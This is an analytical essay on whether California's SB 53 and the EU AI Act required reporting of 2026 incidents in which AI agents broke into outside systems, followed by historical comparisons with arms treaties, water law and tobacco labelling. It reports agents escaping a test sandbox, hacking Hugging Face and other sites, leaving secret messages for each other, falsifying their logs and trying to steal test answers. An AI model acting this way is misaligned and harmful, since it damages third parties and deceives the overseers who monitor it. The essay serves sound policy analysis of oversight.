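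| Monitor agents | Hard: neither SB 53 nor Article 55 sets a specific standard | Medium, with costs that grow as agents do more | Medium with complete logs and planted tests; hard without them |

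## What the reporting laws caught when AI agents broke into systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI models had got into outside organisations' computer systems without any human directing them to. California's disclosure law, SB 53, had been in force since January, but as far as outsiders can tell, none of the incidents came to light because of a reporting duty. A disclosure law ought to be useful here, because the companies knew things that officials needed to know.

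### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

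| Kind | What has to happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | Someone copies, changes or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm resulting from that risk |
| Loss of control | A frontier model escapes control | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | None, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

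Three of the four categories require harm, partly because legislators narrowed the bill to incidents that "actually result in harm", in the words of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This limits what the state can learn, because officials would probably hear from the victims anyway if an AI system killed someone or did a billion dollars of damage. A company can much more easily keep quiet about an intrusion that injures nobody, and only the deception category might cover one.

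The definition does not require the harm to happen in California, so an incident in Germany or Australia can count.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and nobody stole OpenAI's model weights, so the case did not meet the laws' definitions of theft, catastrophe or loss of control.

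At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state Office of Emergency Services, said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report in the case (transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He acknowledged that the state knew about the summer's incidents because companies had disclosed them voluntarily.

Snow did not explain how he had ruled out deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* offers one explanation, that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

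There is also some evidence of deception. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. If they did this to get around OpenAI's monitoring, California's reporting requirement would apply only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which can be reasonably argued either way. The statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and the agents had done both. But they were trying to steal the answers to a test, which is far from 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

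METR published its findings in late August, after Snow testified. In September his office still defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every security problem.

A somewhat wider reporting duty would not necessarily produce too many trivial reports, which California's working group had also warned against. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. If the law had required developers to report unauthorised access to other people's systems, Anthropic would have had to file three reports from that search.

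It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. When Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports, Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on sharing information. OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED.

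The public first heard of the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face, on 16 July. The company had detected and stopped the intrusion but didn't know whose models were responsible. OpenAI worked out that the models were its own and disclosed its role days later.

### Three other cases

In May, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies.

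| Incident | Closest category in SB 53 | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| German website, May | Loss of control, but no known injury | Reuters linked it to OpenAI in September |
| Medicare portal, June | Loss of control, but no known injury | The Australian government was not told until September |
| Hugging Face, July | Deception, if it showed increased catastrophic risk | Hugging Face announced the breach; OpenAI took responsibility days later |
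| Actions on websites, reported in October | Loss of control, but no known injury | Anthropic published its own account |

None of these cases is publicly known to have led to a report under SB 53. The law's loss-of-control category required a report in the German, Australian and Anthropic cases only if somebody was injured. The Australian prime minister said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". SB 53 makes no provision for unacceptable incidents whose direct effects are minor.

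SB 53 also encourages but does not require reports about models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. In one of Anthropic's cases, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police marked the tip as spam. The police later called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable". Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models. If its training fell below the threshold, Anthropic would have had no duty under SB 53 to report the incident, even if the false tip had got somebody hurt.

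Kyla Guru, Anthropic's cyber threats policy manager, told the August hearing that one of the models in the cases the company found that summer was not a frontier model, and asked whether the law's threshold should be lower.

A person who breaks into a computer system can commit a crime without injuring anybody. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face, it would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. California's data-breach law requires disclosure even when nobody is injured, but only the company that was hacked has to make it. No equivalent law requires the developer of the intruding agent to tell the public.

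SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework may also apply, because the framework must cover the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. If OpenAI broke its framework before the Hugging Face break-in, it could owe a fine whether or not the incident was reportable. California's attorney general, who enforces the law, has announced an investigation into the break-in.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

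Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
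- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition covers more than SB 53 does. It can include harm to property below $1 billion and violations of rights that injure nobody. But it does not mention unauthorised access to a computer system, so lawyers can disagree about whether a break-in counts.

The strongest argument that the EU AI Act makes a break-in reportable in itself comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Under the code, a company should report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that its model was involved. The counterargument is that the code is voluntary and cannot add a category to the Act, so a break-in is reportable only if it leads to one of the four harms the Act lists.

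A break-in could still meet the definition because of its consequences. Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, so a break-in in which an agent exposed Europeans' personal data might qualify. That argument is harder to make in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's John Lindsay said at the August hearing that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

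The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released, so the exemption might cover only some of the models involved. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but that rule was written for planned trials, and it is unclear whether it covers a laboratory test that reaches the real world by accident.

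The break-in at the German website is the clearest case for European regulators because the target was in the EU. Whether it was a serious incident depends on what the agents damaged or exposed. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported it, because the Act does not require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives. If OpenAI did not report it, the company faced little immediate penalty, because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

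### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, as well as after release, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

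Monitoring agents would fix a weakness in the reporting duty, though it is costly and imperfect. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so the deadline does not start if the developer fails to notice what its agents are doing. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion.

OpenAI defined a serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. This definition would not require an injury or even a successful break-in. It fits the Hugging Face case closely and would probably cover the Medicare breach. It would not cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which exposed no confidential information, or an agent that deceived its developer without attacking anyone else.

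Some people suspected that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, says that the cost of staff and monitoring technology could form a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had said that its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had also made Kimura's argument in 2025, when it was lobbying for fewer state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura's criticism is more credible because his company sells systems for controlling AI and might gain customers from a monitoring rule.

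The suspicion is weaker if the rule applies only to the models SB 53 already covers, because few start-ups can afford to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would be stronger if legislators later lowered the threshold, as Guru suggested they might. Kimura himself accepts that the proposal could both help OpenAI commercially and be necessary for safety.

OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August, and legislators do not appear to have amended SB 53 in that time. They did pass other AI bills, including AB 1405 and SB 813, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights. These two create a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent organisations to verify it. They may make audits more common, but the auditing system does not require companies to tell the state about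 a break-in.

The Assembly returned to the subject at an oversight hearing on 27 October. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session. Ziosi and colleagues, who support SB 53's general approach, also say that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

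Legislators can define an incident without requiring harm, as other bills show. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, describes a federal bill called FRONTIER with four triggers for a report, three of which require no harm. Developers would have 72 hours to report, the same deadline as in SB 1047, which also covered incidents that only raised the risk of harm. Senator Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote the bill and was running for Congress, so he had reasons to say so, but the text supports him if the break-in raised the risk of the large-scale harm the bill was meant to prevent.

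### Whether voluntary disclosure was enough

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that the public learned about these incidents anyway, and that the law may have helped. A developer that must publish a safety framework and answer questions about it has more reason to be open. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that hid a break-in while assuring the public that its controls worked could be taking a legal risk, even if it had no duty to report the break-in.

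The voluntary accounts also contained far more detail than a report under SB 53 would. The report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Companies submit it confidentially through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the public cannot obtain it through a records request. METR's investigation showed that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the companies' own disclosures were "probably more helpful" than what the state would get under SB 53.

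But it is hard to credit the law with these disclosures. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI came forward, and OpenAI might have expected investigators to trace the attack to it. Anthropic said it had searched its logs because of OpenAI's disclosure, which is evidence that one company's openness can encourage another's, but not that SB 53 prompted the first disclosure.

The companies also controlled what they disclosed and when. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from their report about what the agents did, but much less about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

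The delays in the other cases are harder to reconcile with the claim that voluntary disclosure is enough. Australia did not learn of a breach in its health system for about three months. Reuters, not OpenAI, revealed the company's link to the German website, about four months after the hijacking. If OpenAI knew about either incident at the time, a 15-day deadline that covered break-ins would have brought a report to California much sooner, though not necessarily to Australia or Germany.

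Judging voluntary disclosure by the publicly known cases is also a problem, because they leave out any incident that a company successfully concealed. In July, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers had revealed no similar events, and warned that this did not mean none had happened. By 10 August, Meta had disclosed one such event.

California's first anonymised report on critical safety incidents is due by 1 January 2027. If the Office of Emergency Services counts only incidents that meet SB 53's definition and maintains its view of the Hugging Face case, the report could correctly record no critical safety incidents for 2026.

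## Earlier cases where only the checkable part was regulated

Decades later, we can more easily judge whether lawmakers regulated the right part of a problem. For each case below, the questions are whether negotiators or legislators chose the part because they could check it, how much of the harm came from that part, and what happened to the rest. Two Cold War arms agreements and an American pollution law covered mainly what was easier to check. The Biological Weapons Convention instead banned an entire class of weapons without any means of verification.

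### The test ban of 1963

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was almost double the designers' prediction, and the fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and the people of a nearby atoll. Talks on ending nuclear tests began the following year and took eight years to produce a treaty. The main obstacle, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, was verification, especially of underground explosions.

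Other countries can detect the radioactive debris from a nuclear explosion in the open air, but they can mistake the tremor from an underground one for an earthquake. In 1958 experts from eight countries designed a monitoring network for a test ban, with 170 to 180 stations on land and ten on ships. They agreed that inspectors would still have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Later American tests showed that the experts had overestimated how well instruments could distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. The United States eventually offered to accept seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

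A ban that left out underground tests needed no inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in September 1961, but the Soviet Union had just resumed testing and refused. In July 1963 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, report that he ruled out even one inspection, saying it would help spies. Negotiators then agreed within ten days on a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans.

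Ease of checking therefore strongly influenced the treaty's scope. But the exempted tests were also the ones the American military wanted to keep. Kennedy won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising an aggressive programme of underground testing.

Concern about checking made the treaty broader in one respect. It bans peaceful nuclear explosions as well as weapon tests in the three environments, because negotiators saw no easy way to tell the two apart.

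The table adds up the yearly counts in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* for the three countries that negotiated the treaty. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997) takes nearly identical figures from the yearbook of SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments.

| American, Soviet and British tests | In the atmosphere or under water | Underground | Total |
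|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–1963 | 402 | 135 | 537 |
| 1964–1973 | 0 | 566 | 566 |

The three governments tested slightly more often in the decade after the treaty than in the decade before, although the earlier period includes a pause of almost three years. During the Cold War they carried out 593 tests up to the end of 1963 and 1,199 afterwards. The later tests were all underground.

Fallout nevertheless declined sharply. *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, an assessment by the United Nations committee on radiation, estimates that the average person's annual dose from atmospheric tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and dropped below 0.006 in the 1990s. The peak was about a twentieth of the average dose from natural sources, but people living downwind of the test sites received far more than the average.

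The treaty cannot be credited with all of that decline, because the 1963 peak followed an exceptional burst of testing in 1961 and 1962 that might not have continued. France and China did not sign the treaty and carried out another 69 atmospheric tests between them, the last in 1980. Underground tests could also leak. The UN committee describes releases as infrequent, while the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* says that many underground blasts vented radioactive material. Still, nearly all the fallout came from the tests that the treaty banned, so moving explosions underground protected people's health even though the number of explosions did not fall.

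Moving nuclear tests underground did much less to slow the arms race, because engineers could keep developing new warheads there. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, thinks the treaty barely limited the superpowers but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive. Kimball and Boese are more doubtful that it slowed the spread, since China tested its first bomb a year later and other countries followed.

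### Launchers and warheads

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced it, stopped both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles and capped the number of launchers on submarines. It was to last five years.

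Each side would check the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and neither was allowed to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide what the other was looking for. Satellites could photograph a missile silo or a submarine under construction, but the images could not show how many warheads were inside a missile's nose cone. The agreement set no limit on warheads and allowed both countries to modernise their missiles.

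That exemption mattered because engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. Such a missile is called a MIRV, for "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle". The table uses estimates from *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, a study by Norris, Arkin and Cochran for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

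| | US, 1972 | US, 1982 | USSR, 1972 | USSR, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,593 | 2,050 | 2,388 |
| Warheads on those missiles | 4,028 | 7,131 | 2,005 | 8,336 |
| Warheads per launcher | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| All strategic warheads, including those for bombers | 7,601 | 10,515 | 2,573 | 8,904 |

Together the United States and the Soviet Union had 6 per cent more missile launchers in 1982 than in 1972, but more than two and a half times as many warheads on them. The US Defense Department published lower figures, partly because it counted bomber weapons differently, but they show the same trend. Its American total rose from 5,700 in mid-1972 to 9,000 at the start of 1981, and its Soviet total from 2,500 to 7,000.

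The limit did restrain what it covered. The Soviet Union had 701 launchers for intercontinental missiles in 1967 and 1,547 in 1972, but never more than 1,587 after that. The United States gave up less, because it had stopped adding launchers years earlier, at 1,054. *Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972), which appear to be talking points for American officials, recommend telling critics that the United States had "no ongoing offensive programs which are affected by the agreements".

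Multiple warheads made a war more destructive and also made it more tempting to strike first, a danger that a limit on launchers does not address. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 destroys 500 silos and has no missiles left, while the victim still has 500. If every missile has three warheads, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. Submarines at sea could still retaliate, but in a crisis each side would have reason to fear losing its land-based missiles and to fire them early.

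### Whether a warhead ban was too hard to check

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) finds in the American records that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger asked for inspections as part of a MIRV ban because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. Congress wanted a ban and Nixon did not, so making an offer with an unacceptable condition let him appear to have tried. This finding complicates the simplest explanation for the gap, which is that a ban would have required inspections the Soviet Union would not accept, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff did argue that inspections were necessary.

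Several groups of advisers, including Kissinger's own scientific consultants and a presidential committee on arms control, told Nixon or Kissinger that American intelligence could monitor a ban on MIRVs without inspections. Monitoring depended on test flights, when a MIRV has to release its warheads and satellites and radar could observe it. Once engineers had finished testing, a missile with several warheads looked like any other. The United States ran its flight tests from August 1968 to the summer of 1970, while the Soviet Union did not begin until 1973. The best opportunity to check a ban therefore passed while the two governments were still negotiating.

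Another flaw in the American offer of April 1970 was that it would have banned testing and deploying MIRVs but not producing them. An American involved in the talks told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that this would have let the United States stockpile a weapon it had already tested while preventing the Soviet Union from developing one. The American delegation asked for permission to add a ban on production, but Washington refused. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing.

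None of this proves that Nixon could have got a MIRV ban. The Soviet Union might have refused, since it was behind and a ban on testing would have kept it there. The same American told WGBH that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have agreed anyway, but Kissinger thought otherwise. Kieninger acknowledges that nobody knows how Moscow would have answered a proposal for a complete freeze, because Nixon would not let his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, make one. There is stronger evidence that verification was not the main obstacle. In October 1969 Nixon told Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on".

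Smith had warned in 1969 that if an agreement left some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". He was right about where the growth would come, but it began before SALT I. The number of warheads on American missiles had already more than doubled between 1969 and 1972. On the day the two leaders signed SALT I, they also signed a treaty limiting missile defences, which weakened the official case for putting multiple warheads on each missile (MIRVs). The Pentagon had wanted MIRVs largely to overwhelm such defences, but it kept deploying them after the treaty restricted each side to 200 interceptors, 100 at each of two sites, according to the OSD Historical Office, the Pentagon's history office.

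The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974. By then Kissinger wanted the limits he had resisted, but he had little left to offer in return. According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the next agreement, signed in 1979, restricted MIRVs only moderately.

### Pipes and farm runoff

The US Clean Water Act of 1972 makes it illegal to discharge pollutants into the nation's waters from a "point source" without a permit. The Act defines a point source as a "discernible, confined and discrete conveyance", such as a pipe or ditch. Factories, sewage works and large feedlots need permits, but most farms do not.

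Pollution from a pipe is much easier to regulate than pollution from a field. An inspector can take a sample where the pipe meets the river, compare it with the permit and know whom to fine. Rain washes fertiliser and manure off thousands of fields, in amounts that depend on the weather, the soil and what each farmer spread weeks before. Earlier federal law had set standards for the river itself, and when the water did not meet them, officials had struggled to prove which polluter was responsible. Limits on each pipe solved that problem for factories and towns, but not for fields.

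Farmers' political influence and the states' traditional control over land use also protected agriculture from regulation. The Clean Water Act left most runoff to state planning, and Congress later added grants for voluntary measures. In 1977 Congress exempted water draining off irrigated fields from the permit system. The exemption applies even where the water reaches the river through a ditch or pipe that an inspector could easily sample, so the difficulty of monitoring cannot explain it.

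Water quality improved while the permits and large federal grants for sewage treatment were in place. The economists David Keiser and Joseph Shapiro analysed 50 million pollution readings and found that the share of waters failing the standard for fishing fell by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. They also reported that more than half of the country's river and stream miles still violated pollution standards.

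Much of the remaining pollution comes from farms. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) names agricultural runoff as the leading cause of damage to water quality in the rivers and streams states have assessed. In its 2018–19 national survey, more than 40 per cent of river and stream miles were in poor condition because of excess nitrogen, and a similar share because of excess phosphorus. Fertiliser and manure contain both nutrients, though so does sewage. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2008 that farming supplied more than 70 per cent of the nitrogen and phosphorus reaching the Gulf of Mexico from the Mississippi basin. There they feed algae whose decay uses up the oxygen, leaving a large area each summer where most fish cannot live.

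Cutting pollution from pipes raises runoff's share of the total even if the amount from runoff stays the same. These figures therefore do not mean that the Act moved pollution from factories to farms, especially since a factory cannot turn its waste into farm runoff. Suppose pipes once released 60 tonnes of a pollutant and fields 40, and permits then cut the amount from pipes by 80 per cent, to 12 tonnes. That would remove almost half of the pollution and raise the fields' share to 77 per cent, though fields released no more than before. Stricter limits on pipes could then remove at most another 12 tonnes.

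### A complete ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, has none of these gaps. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, or weapons and equipment designed to deliver them.

A ban that depends on purpose is very hard to check, because the same bacteria and fermentation tanks can serve a vaccine factory or a weapons programme, and a military laboratory can legitimately study anthrax to protect soldiers from it. The convention has no inspection system. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

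Nixon accepted this arrangement the same year he signed SALT I. He had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, and his advisers considered them unreliable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. He therefore gave up little by signing, and could retaliate with other weapons if an enemy cheated. The contrast with MIRVs suggests that how strongly governments insist on verification depends partly on how much they want to keep the weapon.

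The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its secret programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared weapons from the agents of anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

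Western governments had suspected a violation soon after the Sverdlovsk deaths but could not prove it. Inspectors with a right to visit might have found evidence sooner, or they might have found a pharmaceutical factory whose staff could plausibly explain every tank. Negotiators spent years in the 1990s working on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

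The ban did some good by making it illegal to possess these weapons. A government that wants them has to hide them and risk a scandal if a scientist talks. A hidden programme can also be less useful for frightening an enemy. But nobody could have relied on the convention to protect them from the country with the largest programme.

### When the harm moves

The test ban worked against fallout and failed to slow testing, although both results came from the same shift underground. A rough formula shows how this is possible. The share of the total harm that a rule removes is

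c × s × (1 − d × h)

The activity the rule covers causes a share s of the harm, and a fraction c of that activity stops. For each unit that stops, d units appear somewhere the rule does not reach, and each of these does h times as much harm as the unit that stopped.

For the three countries that negotiated the test ban, c was 1, because they stopped testing in the atmosphere completely. Suppose every test contributed equally to the arms race. In the decade up to 1963, 402 of their 537 tests were in the atmosphere or under water, so s was 0.75. In the next decade they carried out 431 more underground tests than before, or 1.07 for each of the 402 that the treaty would have banned. An underground test was as useful as the one it replaced, so h was 1:

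1 × 0.75 × (1 − 1.07 × 1) ≈ −0.05

By this measure, the treaty removed none of the harm, and testing rose by about 5 per cent. The calculation attributes the whole increase in underground testing to the treaty, although the United States had already been moving its tests underground. For fallout, s was close to 1 and h was close to zero. If an underground test released 1 per cent as much radioactivity as an atmospheric one, the same shift would remove about 99 per cent of the fallout.

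A partial rule therefore works well if the people it restricts cannot switch to something unregulated, or if what they switch to is much less harmful. The Clean Water Act met the first condition, since factories could not become farms, and its main weakness was that s was too small. SALT I met neither condition, because both governments could add warheads to the launchers they already had, and a missile with several warheads was more dangerous in a crisis than several missiles with one each, so h may have been greater than 1.

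Being able to check a rule mainly raises c, the share of the covered harm that the rule stops. The Biological Weapons Convention had the largest possible s, the share of the harm covered, but no inspections to raise c. A checkable rule that covers 30 per cent of the harm, stops 90 per cent of what it covers and displaces no harm elsewhere removes 27 per cent of the total. A complete ban without inspections does better only if it removes more than that. The number of countries that comply is a poor guide to how much harm such a ban removes, because most members of the convention never had a biological weapons programme to give up.

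## Whether weak first rules lead to stronger ones

The governments that signed the 1963 partial test ban declared in its preamble that they wanted to end all nuclear tests. A treaty banning all tests opened for signature 33 years later and has never entered into force. Supporters of SB 53 also call it a first step, so it matters whether weak rules usually lead to stronger ones.

A weak rule can displace a strong one. Voters may think the government has dealt with the problem, the rule may override stricter laws elsewhere, or it may protect companies from lawsuits that would have forced them to change. But a weak rule can also lead to a stronger one, as officials gain experience and evidence and some firms come to profit from regulation and ask for more of it.

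A weak rule's effect on the chance of a stronger one passing can easily outweigh its direct effect. Suppose a strong law would remove 60 per cent of some harm and has a 40 per cent chance of passing, which gives an expected reduction of 24 per cent. A weak law would remove 5 per cent of the harm until the strong one replaced it.

| Effect of the weak law | Chance of the strong law | Expected reduction in harm |
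|---|---|---|
| Prepares | 50% | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 5 = 32.5% |
| None | 40% | 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 5 = 27% |
| Displaces | 30% | 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 5 = 21.5% |

In this example, the weak law does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of the strong one by more than about 5.5 percentage points.

### The cigarette label

In January 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. That June, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, adopted a rule requiring every cigarette pack and advertisement to warn that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases.

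Congress intervened before the rule took effect. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required only a milder sentence, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and only on packs. It barred agencies and states from requiring a different health warning on packs or, until July 1969, any warning in advertisements. Tobacco companies preferred a single mild federal label to the commission's rule and the prospect of different laws in different states. Technical difficulty played no part in the exclusion of advertisements, since a company can print a sentence in a magazine advertisement as easily as on a pack.

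The law also helped its critics by setting an expiry date for its block on advertising warnings, so regulators could prepare. In early 1969 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette advertising from radio and television, and the Federal Trade Commission revived its own plan for warnings in advertisements. Congress had to return to the subject, and its next law, signed in April 1970, strengthened the warning on packs and took cigarette advertisements off the air from January 1971.

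In exchange, the industry got a broader, permanent override of state law. States could no longer impose any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of correctly labelled cigarettes. The effect on lawsuits became clear only in 1992, when the Supreme Court decided *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*. Rose Cipollone, who started smoking in 1942, had died of lung cancer in 1984, and a jury had awarded her husband $400,000. The court held that the 1965 law did not block claims for damages, but that its replacement blocked claims that companies should have put more or clearer warnings in their advertising after 1969. Her family dropped the case later that year.

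The label law only partly protected tobacco companies from lawsuits. The court let smokers sue for fraud and broken promises, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The 44 years that passed before Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco can't be blamed entirely on the label law either, because such a powerful industry would have fought stronger rules anyway. But the law did block a stricter rule that a regulator had already adopted.

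### A mild policy and support for a tax

Displacement can also happen without any legal override, if a mild policy makes people less willing to accept a costly one. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested this in six experiments, published in 2019, with about 4,400 participants. Most were online volunteers paid 50 cents for a short survey.

In the first experiment, participants imagined they were policymakers deciding whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Half could choose either the tax or nothing. The other half could also choose a "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out, alone or with the tax. Support for the tax was 70 per cent in the first group and 55 per cent in the second.

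Later experiments varied the costs, the order and the subject. The table gives support for the costly policy.

| Costly policy and mild policy | People compared | Costly policy alone or first | Mild policy also offered or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax; green nudge | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| The same, repeated | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| The same, stressing the tax's cost | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| The same, new participants | 402 | 45% | 26% |
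| Carbon tax; pension nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax; green nudge, one decision at a time | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Higher social security tax; pension nudge | 401 | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax; green nudge, policy school alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Higher social security tax; pension nudge, policy school alumni | 320 | 64% | 54% |
| Carbon tax; green nudge, final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% |

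A mild policy lowered support for a stronger one only when both addressed the same problem. The pension nudge did not affect support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to pass two policies at once. Support fell in all nine comparisons, though four of the drops were too small to be statistically significant on their own. Across the climate experiments, the average drop was 0.30 standard deviations, or roughly 15 percentage points. In several cases, the drop turned a majority for the tax into a minority.

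Two messages also removed the effect in the final experiment. Support for the tax returned to 72 per cent when the researchers explained how little the nudge would do for emissions, and it was 73 per cent when they pointed out that the revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes. Neither message noticeably changed support for the nudge.

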